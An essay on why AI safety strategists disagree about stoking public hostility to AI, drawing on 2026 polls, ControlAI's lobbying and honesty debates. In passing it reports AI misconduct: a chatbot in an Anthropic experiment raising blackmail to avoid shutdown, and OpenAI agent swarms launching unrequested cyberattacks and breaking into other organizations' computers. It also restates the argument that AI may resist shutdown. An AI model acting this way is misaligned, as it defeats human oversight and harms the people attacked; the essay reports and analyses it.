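# Why AI safety strategists disagree about encouraging broad public hostility to AI

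## Public opinion on AI and the two strategies for reducing its dangers

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It includes both technical research on how to control AI systems and political work. Some of the people who do the political work want to rouse the public against AI companies, while others expect that to backfire. This disagreement has become more pressing since 2025, because many Americans have come to dislike AI for their own reasons.

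Most of the worry is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies lead this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train their models and run them for customers in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. To train a model, engineers adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing the rules for its behavior as they would in ordinary programming. They only partly understand what the model has learned.

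Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The best-known argument for it starts from AI companies' aim of building systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Training rewards behavior that looks good to the trainers, which may leave a system with goals that nobody intended. A capable enough system would then have reason to resist correction or shutdown so that it could reach those goals, and people might be unable to shut it down. Critics contest every step of this argument. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began setting it out in the early 2000s, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now hold similar concerns, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

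People who accept the argument tend to want AI development slowed, because research on controlling AI takes time and competition leaves little of it. A company that stops alone loses its lead to a rival, so they are interested in a pause that would bind all the leading developers at once. Under a pause, developers would stop building more capable frontier AI, either temporarily or until stated conditions are met.

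### From the inside strategy to the street

For most of its history, the AI safety movement relied on the "inside strategy" of seeking safety through experts, officials and company staff, with little appeal to the public. Its followers took safety jobs at the frontier companies, advised governments or lobbied from think tanks. They believed that a small number of people make the decisions that matter, and that those people can follow technical arguments too complex for a public campaign. The strategy helped produce American and European rules on AI, but governments have since revoked or moved to weaken some of them. Researchers at Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, called most advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" in a report quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

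The alternative is mass mobilization, in which large numbers of ordinary people press governments and companies through votes, protest and campaigns. Two developments made this strategy more attractive. The first was the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Private persuasion began to look like a weak answer to spending on that scale. The second was distrust of the AI companies. Felix de Simone, an organizer who came to AI from environmental policy, told Transformer that some safety advocates still sorted the companies into good and bad ones, while de Simone thought they were all running the same dangerous race.

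AI safety advocates turned to the public gradually. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. No laboratory paused. The letter drew a great deal of publicity, but it asked laboratories and governments to act, and ordinary readers could do little except sign it.

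In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title is also its thesis. The same month Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London to demand that Google commit to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. Google made no such commitment, but four months later a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause that all other companies joined, and he answered, "I think so."

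Trazzi later organized "Stop the AI Race", a protest that drew about 200 people to the streets of San Francisco on March 21, 2026. Understanding AI describes it as the largest AI safety protest in US history; earlier ones had drawn closer to 25 people. The protest combined the two strategies. Trazzi chose a request that company leaders and employees might support, rather than trying to gather the biggest possible anti-AI crowd. The main intended audience was Anthropic's staff, and some of the speakers stood outside the company's headquarters. The turnout was still small compared with local opposition to data centers. Six months earlier, hundreds of people had attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents, over a single proposed data center.

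In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. This insider's warning reached people whom years of technical papers had not. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, described a surge of public attention to AI risk in its newsletter that month.

### The main parties

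PauseAI, which began in 2023, campaigns for a pause through protest and pressure on legislators, and forbids its members any illegal activity. Its American branch, PauseAI US, employs de Simone and welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they accept its proposed solutions. Stop AI is smaller and more confrontational, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, which started in Britain, is closer to the inside strategy. It briefs legislators on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and encourages the public to write to legislators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, spent years on technical research and now mostly argues in public for an international halt.

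Humans First, by contrast, comes from AI populism, the view that an elite is imposing AI on an unwilling public, which should resist it for that reason. AI populism is easy to confuse with AI safety because both camps attack the same companies. In *The AI factions*, a guide to American AI politics, Gage (2026) explains that the safety camp thinks the technology itself could be catastrophic, while the populists object to who controls it.

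Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, is one of the doubters. In September 2025 he argued against building a popular AI safety movement because he expected it to attract misguided proposals. Andy Masley, a writer on AI and the environment, is best known for arguing that popular claims about data centers' water use are greatly exaggerated. Water is among the most common complaints at local meetings, so a safety campaigner who wants the people complaining as allies has to decide what to say about it.

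Concern about AI crosses party lines in the Senate. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced a bill in March 2026 with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Sanders said jobs, privacy, democracy and human survival were among the things at stake. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, ranks the loss of paying jobs as the top risk from AI and has worked with the Democrat Mark Warner on a bill to track such losses. Hawley did not endorse Sanders's proposal but said it was getting at a "real concern people have".

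### What Americans think of AI

In the debate among strategists, public hostility means a settled negative attitude toward AI, its makers or its infrastructure. A person can know about a risk from AI, or fear it, without being hostile. Polls are poor at separating hostility from awareness or fear, and their results depend a good deal on the answers respondents can choose from.

The figures that campaigners cite most come from an NBC News (2026) survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between February 27 and March 3 with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents rated their feelings on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. For "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", 26% gave a positive rating, 46% a negative one and 27% a neutral one. AI's net rating of minus 20 fell between those of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the deportation agency, at minus 18, and the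 Democratic Party, at minus 22. But only 22% felt very negative about AI, compared with 47% for the agency and 35% for the party. In the same poll, according to Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026), 57% said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite.

Later polls mostly point the same way:

- In September 2026, 70% of more than 7,000 adults told NBC News that they were more worried than excited about AI, as KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reported.
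- In October, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing "too fast", in an AP-NORC poll covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).
- The same month an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll had 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% good. About two-thirds opposed new data centers in the country, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), and still more opposed them in their own communities.

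The AP-NORC question comes closest to what advocates of slowing AI want to know, although people can agree that AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular remedy.

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% of adults said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. But 52% said that it does equal amounts of both, an option the ABC question didn't offer. Much of the anti-AI majority in two-way questions seems to consist of people who would choose a middle position if they could. The share of all adults who saw more harm than good was already 40% in 2023, but among those aged 18 to 29 it rose from 30% that year to 47% in 2026.

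One October poll contradicts the general picture of public hostility to AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), based on a survey of October 1 to 5, reported that 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Opinion of AI therefore improved on this measure around the time Coxon's warning was in the news. People may like a chatbot and still fear its successors, and one month's change may be noise. Even so, the ten-point swing in net favorability is some evidence against the view that the hostility is settled.

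The public's reasons also differ from those of the safety movement. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, thought that voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Mamo said they felt that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control, in a discussion reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

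When Pew Research Center surveyed adults from July 6 to 12, 2026, 51% said they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

Support for regulating AI also appears to be growing in Britain. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest two-yearly survey of the British public, which Transformer cites, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. These figures measure whether regulation would reassure people, not how much they dislike AI, so they can't be compared directly with the American ratings.

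### How much AI matters to voters

A politician deciding whether to act on public opinion about AI needs to know its salience, which is how much the issue matters to people when they vote or act. The evidence on salience is much weaker than the evidence on which side people take, and the measures conflict.

The strictest test is an open-ended question that Gallup (2026) regularly asks in its surveys, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the replies. The table in *Most Important Problem* has no line for AI. The nearest category, computers and technology, was below 0.5% from May to July 2026 and at 1% in August and September. In a sample of about a thousand people, that is a rise from fewer than five respondents to about ten, which could be chance. The rise also came in August, before Coxon resigned,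 so alarm over the resignation cannot explain it.

Other polls that make people choose a single issue give similar results. In March, NBC gave voters a list of nine issues that did not include AI, and 1% volunteered something else. By October, 3% of voters in an NBC poll named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. After the November 3 midterms, in which Democrats won control of Congress, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But according to Mills, when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

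In the NBC exit poll, by contrast, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, a figure that Gage reports and campaigners have often repeated. The gap between 56% and 1% arises because the two questions measure different things. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call several of them major, but if they must pick only one, they will usually pick the cost of living.

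The exit-poll figure may also not reflect concern about AI in general. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, describes the question as one about "AI data centers", which is a narrower topic. It also argues that the low rankings understate the issue, because voters' main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, and those voters may well have given the cost of living as their top concern. That is plausible, and it would explain how voters could rank AI last and still reject data centers in nearly every local ballot measure that day. But if AI affects votes mainly through electricity bills, politicians can respond by lowering the bills without supporting a pause. None of these surveys measured how many people vote based on fear of catastrophe.

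## What counts as encouraging hostility, and what honesty allows

A campaigner can use this public mood in at least four ways, and people who argue over whether to encourage hostility often mean different ones. Informing people means telling them that AI might cause a catastrophe, and why. Raising salience means getting them to give the issue more weight. Allying means working with people who oppose AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs or higher electricity bills. Directing anger means encouraging people to resent particular companies or individuals.

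Of the four acts, only directing anger aims at hostility, but any of them can produce it. Someone who learns that a company may be building a machine that could kill them will probably become angry without a campaigner's encouragement. The distinction still matters because many strategists accept some of these acts and reject others.

Leicht is uneasy even about informing a mass audience. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he was wary of addressing the "lowest common denominator" about extinction before non-experts know enough to contribute usefully. ControlAI doesn't share these doubts, and it also pays to make the issue more salient. It sponsored an episode of the YouTube science series *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Hank Green, the show's star, told the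 newspaper that he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI thus paid for publicity from someone who doesn't share its alarm, let alone any hostility to AI.

Others support alliances with people who have different concerns about AI, but oppose stoking anger. The mathematician and AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that the issues of unfairness, bias and unemployment were crucial to preventing extinction, and that the safety movement should stop treating them as distractions. In the post's subtitle, he also called for "less vilification of OpenAI". The Center for AI Safety wanted public outreach and hired the video producer John Sherman to do it, but parted with him a little over two weeks later over a remark about burning down laboratories.

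Doing one of the four acts also doesn't commit a campaigner to the others. A campaigner could attack Anthropic by name every day and still refuse to march with people who oppose data centers over their water use.

### ControlAI's attempt to win by informing

ControlAI's work in the British Parliament is the best available test of how far informing people can go without much anger. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the group's "Direct Institutional Plan", explained the reasoning in February 2026. Alfour divides political persuasion into four steps:

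- Attention: ControlAI reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through cold emails.
- Information: it publishes explanations for the public and briefs politicians in person.
- Persuasion: people come to care about the risk.
- Action: they do something about it.

ControlAI mostly skips persuasion. Alfour argues that people already care about staying alive, so those who learn of a risk of extinction need little further convincing. He thinks AI policy groups worry about seeming respectable and staying within the range of ideas that politicians consider acceptable, when the main obstacle is that most politicians have never heard of the problem. Some experts had warned ControlAI that lawmakers would not listen to talk of extinction and superintelligence. As evidence that they were wrong, Alfour said that in little more than a year the group had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers,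 and 112 had supported its campaign.

If Alfour is right, a strategist who wants politicians to act has less need for public anger, so it matters how strongly those 112 names support his claim.

Supporters sign a short statement saying that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. A lawmaker can sign without personally predicting extinction, because the statement only reports what others have said about that risk. A member of the governing Labour Party who signs is also asking for something the party had already promised.

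On LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, a critic went through the list of 112 legislators and counted about 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The rest sat in the unelected House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic then searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on different subjects, such as deepfakes and the climate effects of data centers. The critic doubted that any MP ranked an AI takeover among their top five issues.

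Alfour replied that the campaign had also led to two debates in the Lords that January. Hansard (2026), the official transcript, records Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanking ControlAI for its support as he opened the debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence. The critic was not much impressed, because the Lords has little power and debates several subjects a day. Another reader raised an objection to skipping persuasion that I think is more serious. Information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money requires legislators who actually hold the underlying view.

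The number of supporters had grown to 125 by May 5, 2026, according to lgonza and a co-author in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. About three full-time staff did the outreach, and nearly half of the previously uncommitted politicians they met went on to sign. The two writers declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI.

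They also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed of recruitment, though that depends on what one counts. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, nearly twice ControlAI's number in less time. But it started with a sympathetic press and 61% public support, whereas ControlAI started with no contacts and an issue that few politicians had heard of. The comparison most relevant to mass mobilization is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, which won a major climate law with large public support. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Britain passed its Climate Change Act three and a half years after the launch.

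ControlAI also uses public pressure. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, credits its support partly to the thousands of messages that lawmakers have received. But lgonza and the co-author estimate that more than 10,000 emails led directly to only about five to ten signatures. If they are right, most of the signatures came from the briefings.

By the autumn some supporters had done much more than sign. On September 8 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban the development of superintelligence, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it. The government said the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills of this kind very rarely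 become law. Lake, the MP who gave the speech, was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on November 19, according to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

The complaint that no MP treats the issue as a priority therefore looks weaker than it did in February, at least for Sobel and Lake. The complaint about power still stands, since the government has not changed its position. ControlAI also cannot take all the credit for the autumn's activity. Lake cited AI systems that had hacked companies and a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic, and both would have caught politicians' attention without a briefing.

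### The case against making enemies

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (Critch, 2026) defines promoting enmity as drawing attention to it in ways that make it more likely. Enmity differs from conflict because parties in conflict may still look for an arrangement that suits both, while enemies generally don't. A briefing can describe a danger without saying much about who is to blame, but street campaigns and social media posts usually name someone, and Critch thinks many of them do harm.

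Critch explains this using the idea of a utility function, which in decision theory assigns a number to each outcome according to how much a person wants it. Suppose Alice becomes convinced that Bob's utility function is the exact negative of hers. She will expect anything that helps Bob to hurt her, so she has no reason to look for a bargain that benefits them both. If she is wrong about Bob, she will pass up bargains that exist. Critch fears that groups of people, or of people and machines, are more likely to try to destroy each other if they expect to have to. Some strategists add that setting governments against laboratories could speed up AI development.

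The post grades the promotion of enmity on a five-level scale, using two groups whose leaders may hate each other:

| Level | What Alice does |
|---|---|
| None | Says she isn't sure, when someone asks her in private whether the leaders hate each other |
| Minimal | Tells one colleague, who has no ties to either group, that they do |
| Weak | Tells a few colleagues who have ties to the groups |
| Moderate | Says in a meeting with both groups that each wants to destroy the other |
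| Strong | Tells one leader, in a prominent social media post, that the other hates that leader and wants to destroy them |

The audience grows and the wording gets stronger with each level, but what Alice says may be true at every level. Critch argues that an honest person still chooses how often, how loudly and where to mention an enmity. His public example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubted that they would, and was struck that hardly anyone had objected that the post was harmful even if Yudkowsky believed it.

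Several readers answered that naming an adversary is sometimes necessary. One argued that hostility can be one-sided, and that if a company already treats the public or the government as an opponent, the side that fails to notice will lose. In this reader's view, a warning then protects the weaker party and may lead the stronger one to negotiate by imposing consequences for its behavior. The reader saw Yudkowsky's post as such a warning to political leaders. Critch agreed that these warnings can help, but replied that Yudkowsky's attacks on both Hegseth and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had set two camps against each other.

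Another reader thought that anyone who insists on building something likely to destroy humanity is an enemy in the ordinary sense, and that the only sensible aim is to stop them. Another argument is that a campaigner who says a company may kill everyone, then speaks of its leaders as respected colleagues, gives listeners a reason to doubt the warning.

The best reply to these readers came from someone who agreed that the behavior had to stop. A critic can say that people are doing something terrible without condemning their character. Researchers who hear themselves called murderers may conclude that nobody on the other side is worth talking to, and colleagues who might have reasoned with them may give up. The distinction between conduct and character seems more useful to a campaigner than Critch's scale, which would put a sober public warning about a company's actual conduct close to a public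 insult. It also leaves room for anger, since people can be furious about negligence without believing that anyone wishes them dead.

Avoiding enmity can also make people less honest. One reader gave the example of Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who appeared to be far more hostile to each other than ordinary rivals. Some plans for governing AI assume that the heads of the leading companies can cooperate, and anyone who politely keeps quiet about this hostility leaves the planners with a false picture.

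### Whether advocates may use worries they don't share

The dispute about honesty is more about whether campaigners should ally with people who oppose AI for different reasons than about whether they should stir up anger. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI. Campaigners who fear extinction most are therefore tempted to talk about something else. How objectionable that is depends on whether they think the other worry is false, minor, or real but secondary.

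Claims about data centers and water are the main example of a worry that some safety advocates consider false. Masley fears advanced AI but refuses to repeat these claims, even though they might win support for restricting it. He says it is a mistake to think that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. He also objects to a widely read headline about a data center "guzzling" water while people's taps ran dry. The story was about the center's construction, but readers naturally took it to be about normal operation. He thinks a similarly simple fact undermines what readers take away from much of the coverage.

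Those examples are good evidence that particular claims misled people. They don't rule out that some data centers strain a local supply, and residents facing a specific proposal would need the figures for that site. But a campaigner who believes Masley and repeats the bottle-of-water claim anyway is lying, whatever the local facts are.

Masley argues that using misleading arguments against AI would undermine trust in the safety movement. The movement asks people to believe something extraordinary about the future that they can't check for themselves. People know that holders of extreme beliefs sometimes excuse themselves from ordinary rules, so they will watch how advocates behave on simple matters they can check. An advocate caught bending a statistic about water will find it harder to be believed about extinction. Masley adds that bad arguments attract recruits who don't mind bad arguments.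 Once one side uses tricks, its rivals have every reason to use their own, and society becomes worse at changing its mind as evidence comes in. Such arguments can also backfire more directly, because people who think of AI as a wasteful toy are less likely to believe that it could become dangerously capable.

It is unclear how much the public rewards honesty. A sympathetic reader of Masley's post pointed out that people invent stories about effective altruists (members of a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work) no matter how careful effective altruists are, and found it hard to show that public debate rewards this care. Masley has no measurements showing that it does. But he knows of no AI safety group that promotes the false water claims, and he says nobody senior in the movement has asked him to keep quiet. The temptation to lie about water therefore seems rarer than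 one might expect from the argument over it.

The movement's own publicity has more trouble meeting the same standard. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience of content creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to stay running. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The detail may be accurate, but a title that leaves viewers with the wrong idea of the experiment would have the same fault as the headline about the taps. Masley also counts overconfidence about extinction as a breach of trust. That rule is demanding for the movement because most AI experts, according to the Inquirer, consider its claims of imminent danger unsupported by science.

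ControlAI's deepfake campaign raises the question of whether it is honest to campaign on minor worries. Before concentrating on superintelligence, the group ran several short campaigns that helped to get its funding started, including one against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). The LessWrong user Habryka later called that campaign misleading, saying it used cherry-picked statistics to make deepfakes seem a much bigger problem than they are. Habryka also suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down, and argued that heavy regulation of AI over deepfakes would not be worthwhile if there were no risk of extinction. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone, said that the full arguments were in an accompanying report, and asked which passages exaggerated.

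Outsiders can check a campaign's statistics, but only advocates can check their own motives, by asking whether they would still want the measure if it did nothing to slow AI. If they would, the campaign is honest even if it also serves another end. Otherwise, they are asking deepfake victims and their supporters to work for a purpose those people haven't heard about. Advocates can care about both slowing AI and stopping deepfakes, which have humiliated real women. Britain extended its online safety law to chatbots after people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make intimate fake images.

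Sherman's position is easier to defend than the deepfake campaign because he doesn't hide his main concern. "My primary concern is x-risk [existential risk]," he told Transformer, "but I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wants safety advocates to seek out parents worried about their children and neighbors worried about data centers, and to make unsafe AI "bad for business." He said advocates who refuse are stuck. His approach doesn't require anyone to repeat a false statistic, but campaigners who seek out neighbors worried about water will soon have to decide whether to correct them.

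Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for Humans First, calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centers "symptoms" of the same problem, which is that a small group of unaccountable billionaires is gathering enormous power. On this view, a safety advocate who talks about jobs isn't changing the subject. The harms are also real enough to deserve attention for their own sake. An advocate who believes this, as Critch did in 2023 about unfairness and unemployment, can honestly campaign on them.

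Alfour's standard of honesty is stricter in one respect. He thinks that people who believe in extinction risk and work in AI policy are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear. He had cautious policy groups in mind, but the rule also applies to a campaigner who holds that belief and talks to parents about chatbots without ever mentioning extinction. Sherman would meet this standard if he told the parents what he told the reporter.

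McCoy's diagnosis leaves a further difficulty, because allies who see the same problems may want different solutions. If the problem is unaccountable billionaires, public control of the laboratories might solve it. But someone who fears that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system would be just as worried if the government built it, and honesty requires telling allies so before they have won.

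## How public hostility could slow frontier AI

A strategist who thinks it honest to encourage public anger still needs reason to believe that the anger would slow frontier AI. For that to happen, three things have to be true. Public hostility has to make frontier AI harder to build, by making it more expensive, driving away staff or creating political trouble. Companies and politicians then have to respond to these pressures. Finally, their response has to slow the dangerous work itself, since a company could instead change its advertising and carry on as before.

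A post on LessWrong described three ways public hostility could slow frontier AI without a national ban or mass protests. It could make insiders more willing to speak out, draw companies into statements that later constrain them, and create legal and political obstacles to AI development. The writer thought Americans already disliked AI enough, but that the issue wasn't salient enough to them. An essay entered in a 2023 forecasting contest went further, arguing that AI research could become so shameful that talented people and investors would abandon it.

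The events of 2026 are an imperfect test of these ideas because public alarm, frightening AI failures and rapid technical progress all came close together that year. A company that slowed down while people were angry may have done so for another reason.

### Permission for insiders to speak out

Whistleblowers risk their careers, and the LessWrong writer thinks more people will take that risk if they expect the public to welcome what they say. The writer's historical example is the muckraking journalism of the early 1900s. Readers already resented the big monopolies, so reporters knew that attacking them would sell papers. The attacks increased the resentment, which made it easier for President Theodore Roosevelt to break the monopolies up. The post's AI example, a former OpenAI researcher, fits less well because his encouragement came from the AI safety community. This suggests that a small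 circle of admired peers can encourage whistleblowers without the public's help.

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system reliably do what people intend.

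Neither man cited public opinion. It may have emboldened them without their knowing, but other evidence also counts against this. In July, two months before Coxon resigned, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the automation of AI research could carry progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so their employees had little need of public support to sign too. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down deliberately, a milder request than the one implied by CBS News' headline, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

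Public hostility to AI was not unusually high for recent years. Gallup's measure of it was about the same as in 2023, though the technology had changed much more since then.

Insiders seem to have influenced public opinion more than it influenced them. Coxon's warning preceded a surge of public attention and, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), a flood of messages inside Anthropic. Within days, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories.

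### Company statements that later bind

Companies often tell the public what it wants to hear. The LessWrong writer thinks this is useful even when they don't mean it, mainly citing the oil industry. BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and in 2018 ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risks after sustained pressure from investors. The writer accepts that much of this was public relations. But people find it hard to keep saying one thing and doing another, and a company's promises give activists, investors and regulators something to hold it to. The writer adds that the alternative to BP's slogan was no change at all. That seems too generous, because such statements can also placate people who would otherwise have kept pressing for a law.

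On September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI progress. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz connected the executives' change of tone with unpopular data centers, public panic about doom and the coming midterms, and suggested that this change might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

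Amodei gave different reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been greatly speeding up the development of the next generation of AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had also launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that in 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

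The absence of public opinion from Amodei's list proves little, since an executive has little reason to announce that he is slowing down because people dislike his company. OpenAI had already paused some training during the summer because of a cyberattack by its own system, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), and in July Altman had come out in favor of pacing. Both happened before Coxon's resignation, so alarm over it can't have caused them. That alarm could more plausibly explain why four rivals agreed in public on a single Saturday, seven weeks before an election.

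Frightening incidents can also change the views of executives and voters independently. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed people, noted that some experts and commentators who had doubted the danger were becoming more worried too. If executives and voters are reacting to the same incidents, such as hacks, they will seem to influence each other even when they don't.

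That September, politicians and companies may have been responding to fear of a catastrophe rather than hostility to AI. Such fear can grow without people coming to dislike AI more. In Navigator's polls, opinion of AI improved between early September and early October, just when executives were promising the most.

Some of the promises had consequences. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the evaluators had begun work by November. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI's pauses had followed specific failures, but Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. It is therefore the best candidate so far for a slowdown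 that resulted from a public statement.

In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official who has promoted the case against slowing down, publicly dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their talk was a bid to shape regulation in their own favor or an "election-season psyop". Whether or not the dare had any effect, it shows that a company's opponents can use its promises against it even if they dislike what it promised. But Amodei never promised a pause, and he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so people can hold him to a slower pace at most.

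### Whether the response reaches the dangerous work

Skeptics expect companies to answer hostility with public relations. They can cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29. At the meeting, Meta head Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). His remark is the plainest sign that a company leader had public opinion in mind, and the resulting document was weak. It was one page long, voluntary and, in Trump's words, "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves, with several layers of controls and audits.

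That same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. During the presentation, according to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns from their own staff and that, some months later, the company's models had started breaking into other organizations' computers. OpenAI's public statements had not revealed the staff's warnings.

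In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company has less to fear from a limit on the pace of development that binds everyone. Its motive for supporting the limit matters less if the limit actually slows development, but it does matter if the company gets to write the limit.

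The deeper problem is that the public mostly sees products, while much of the catastrophic risk comes from work it doesn't see, such as using an unreleased model to design its successor. A company that wanted only to improve its image could delay a launch and continue that work at full speed. Under one of its November measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is short, and Amodei presented it as an experiment, but it does restrict this kind of work.

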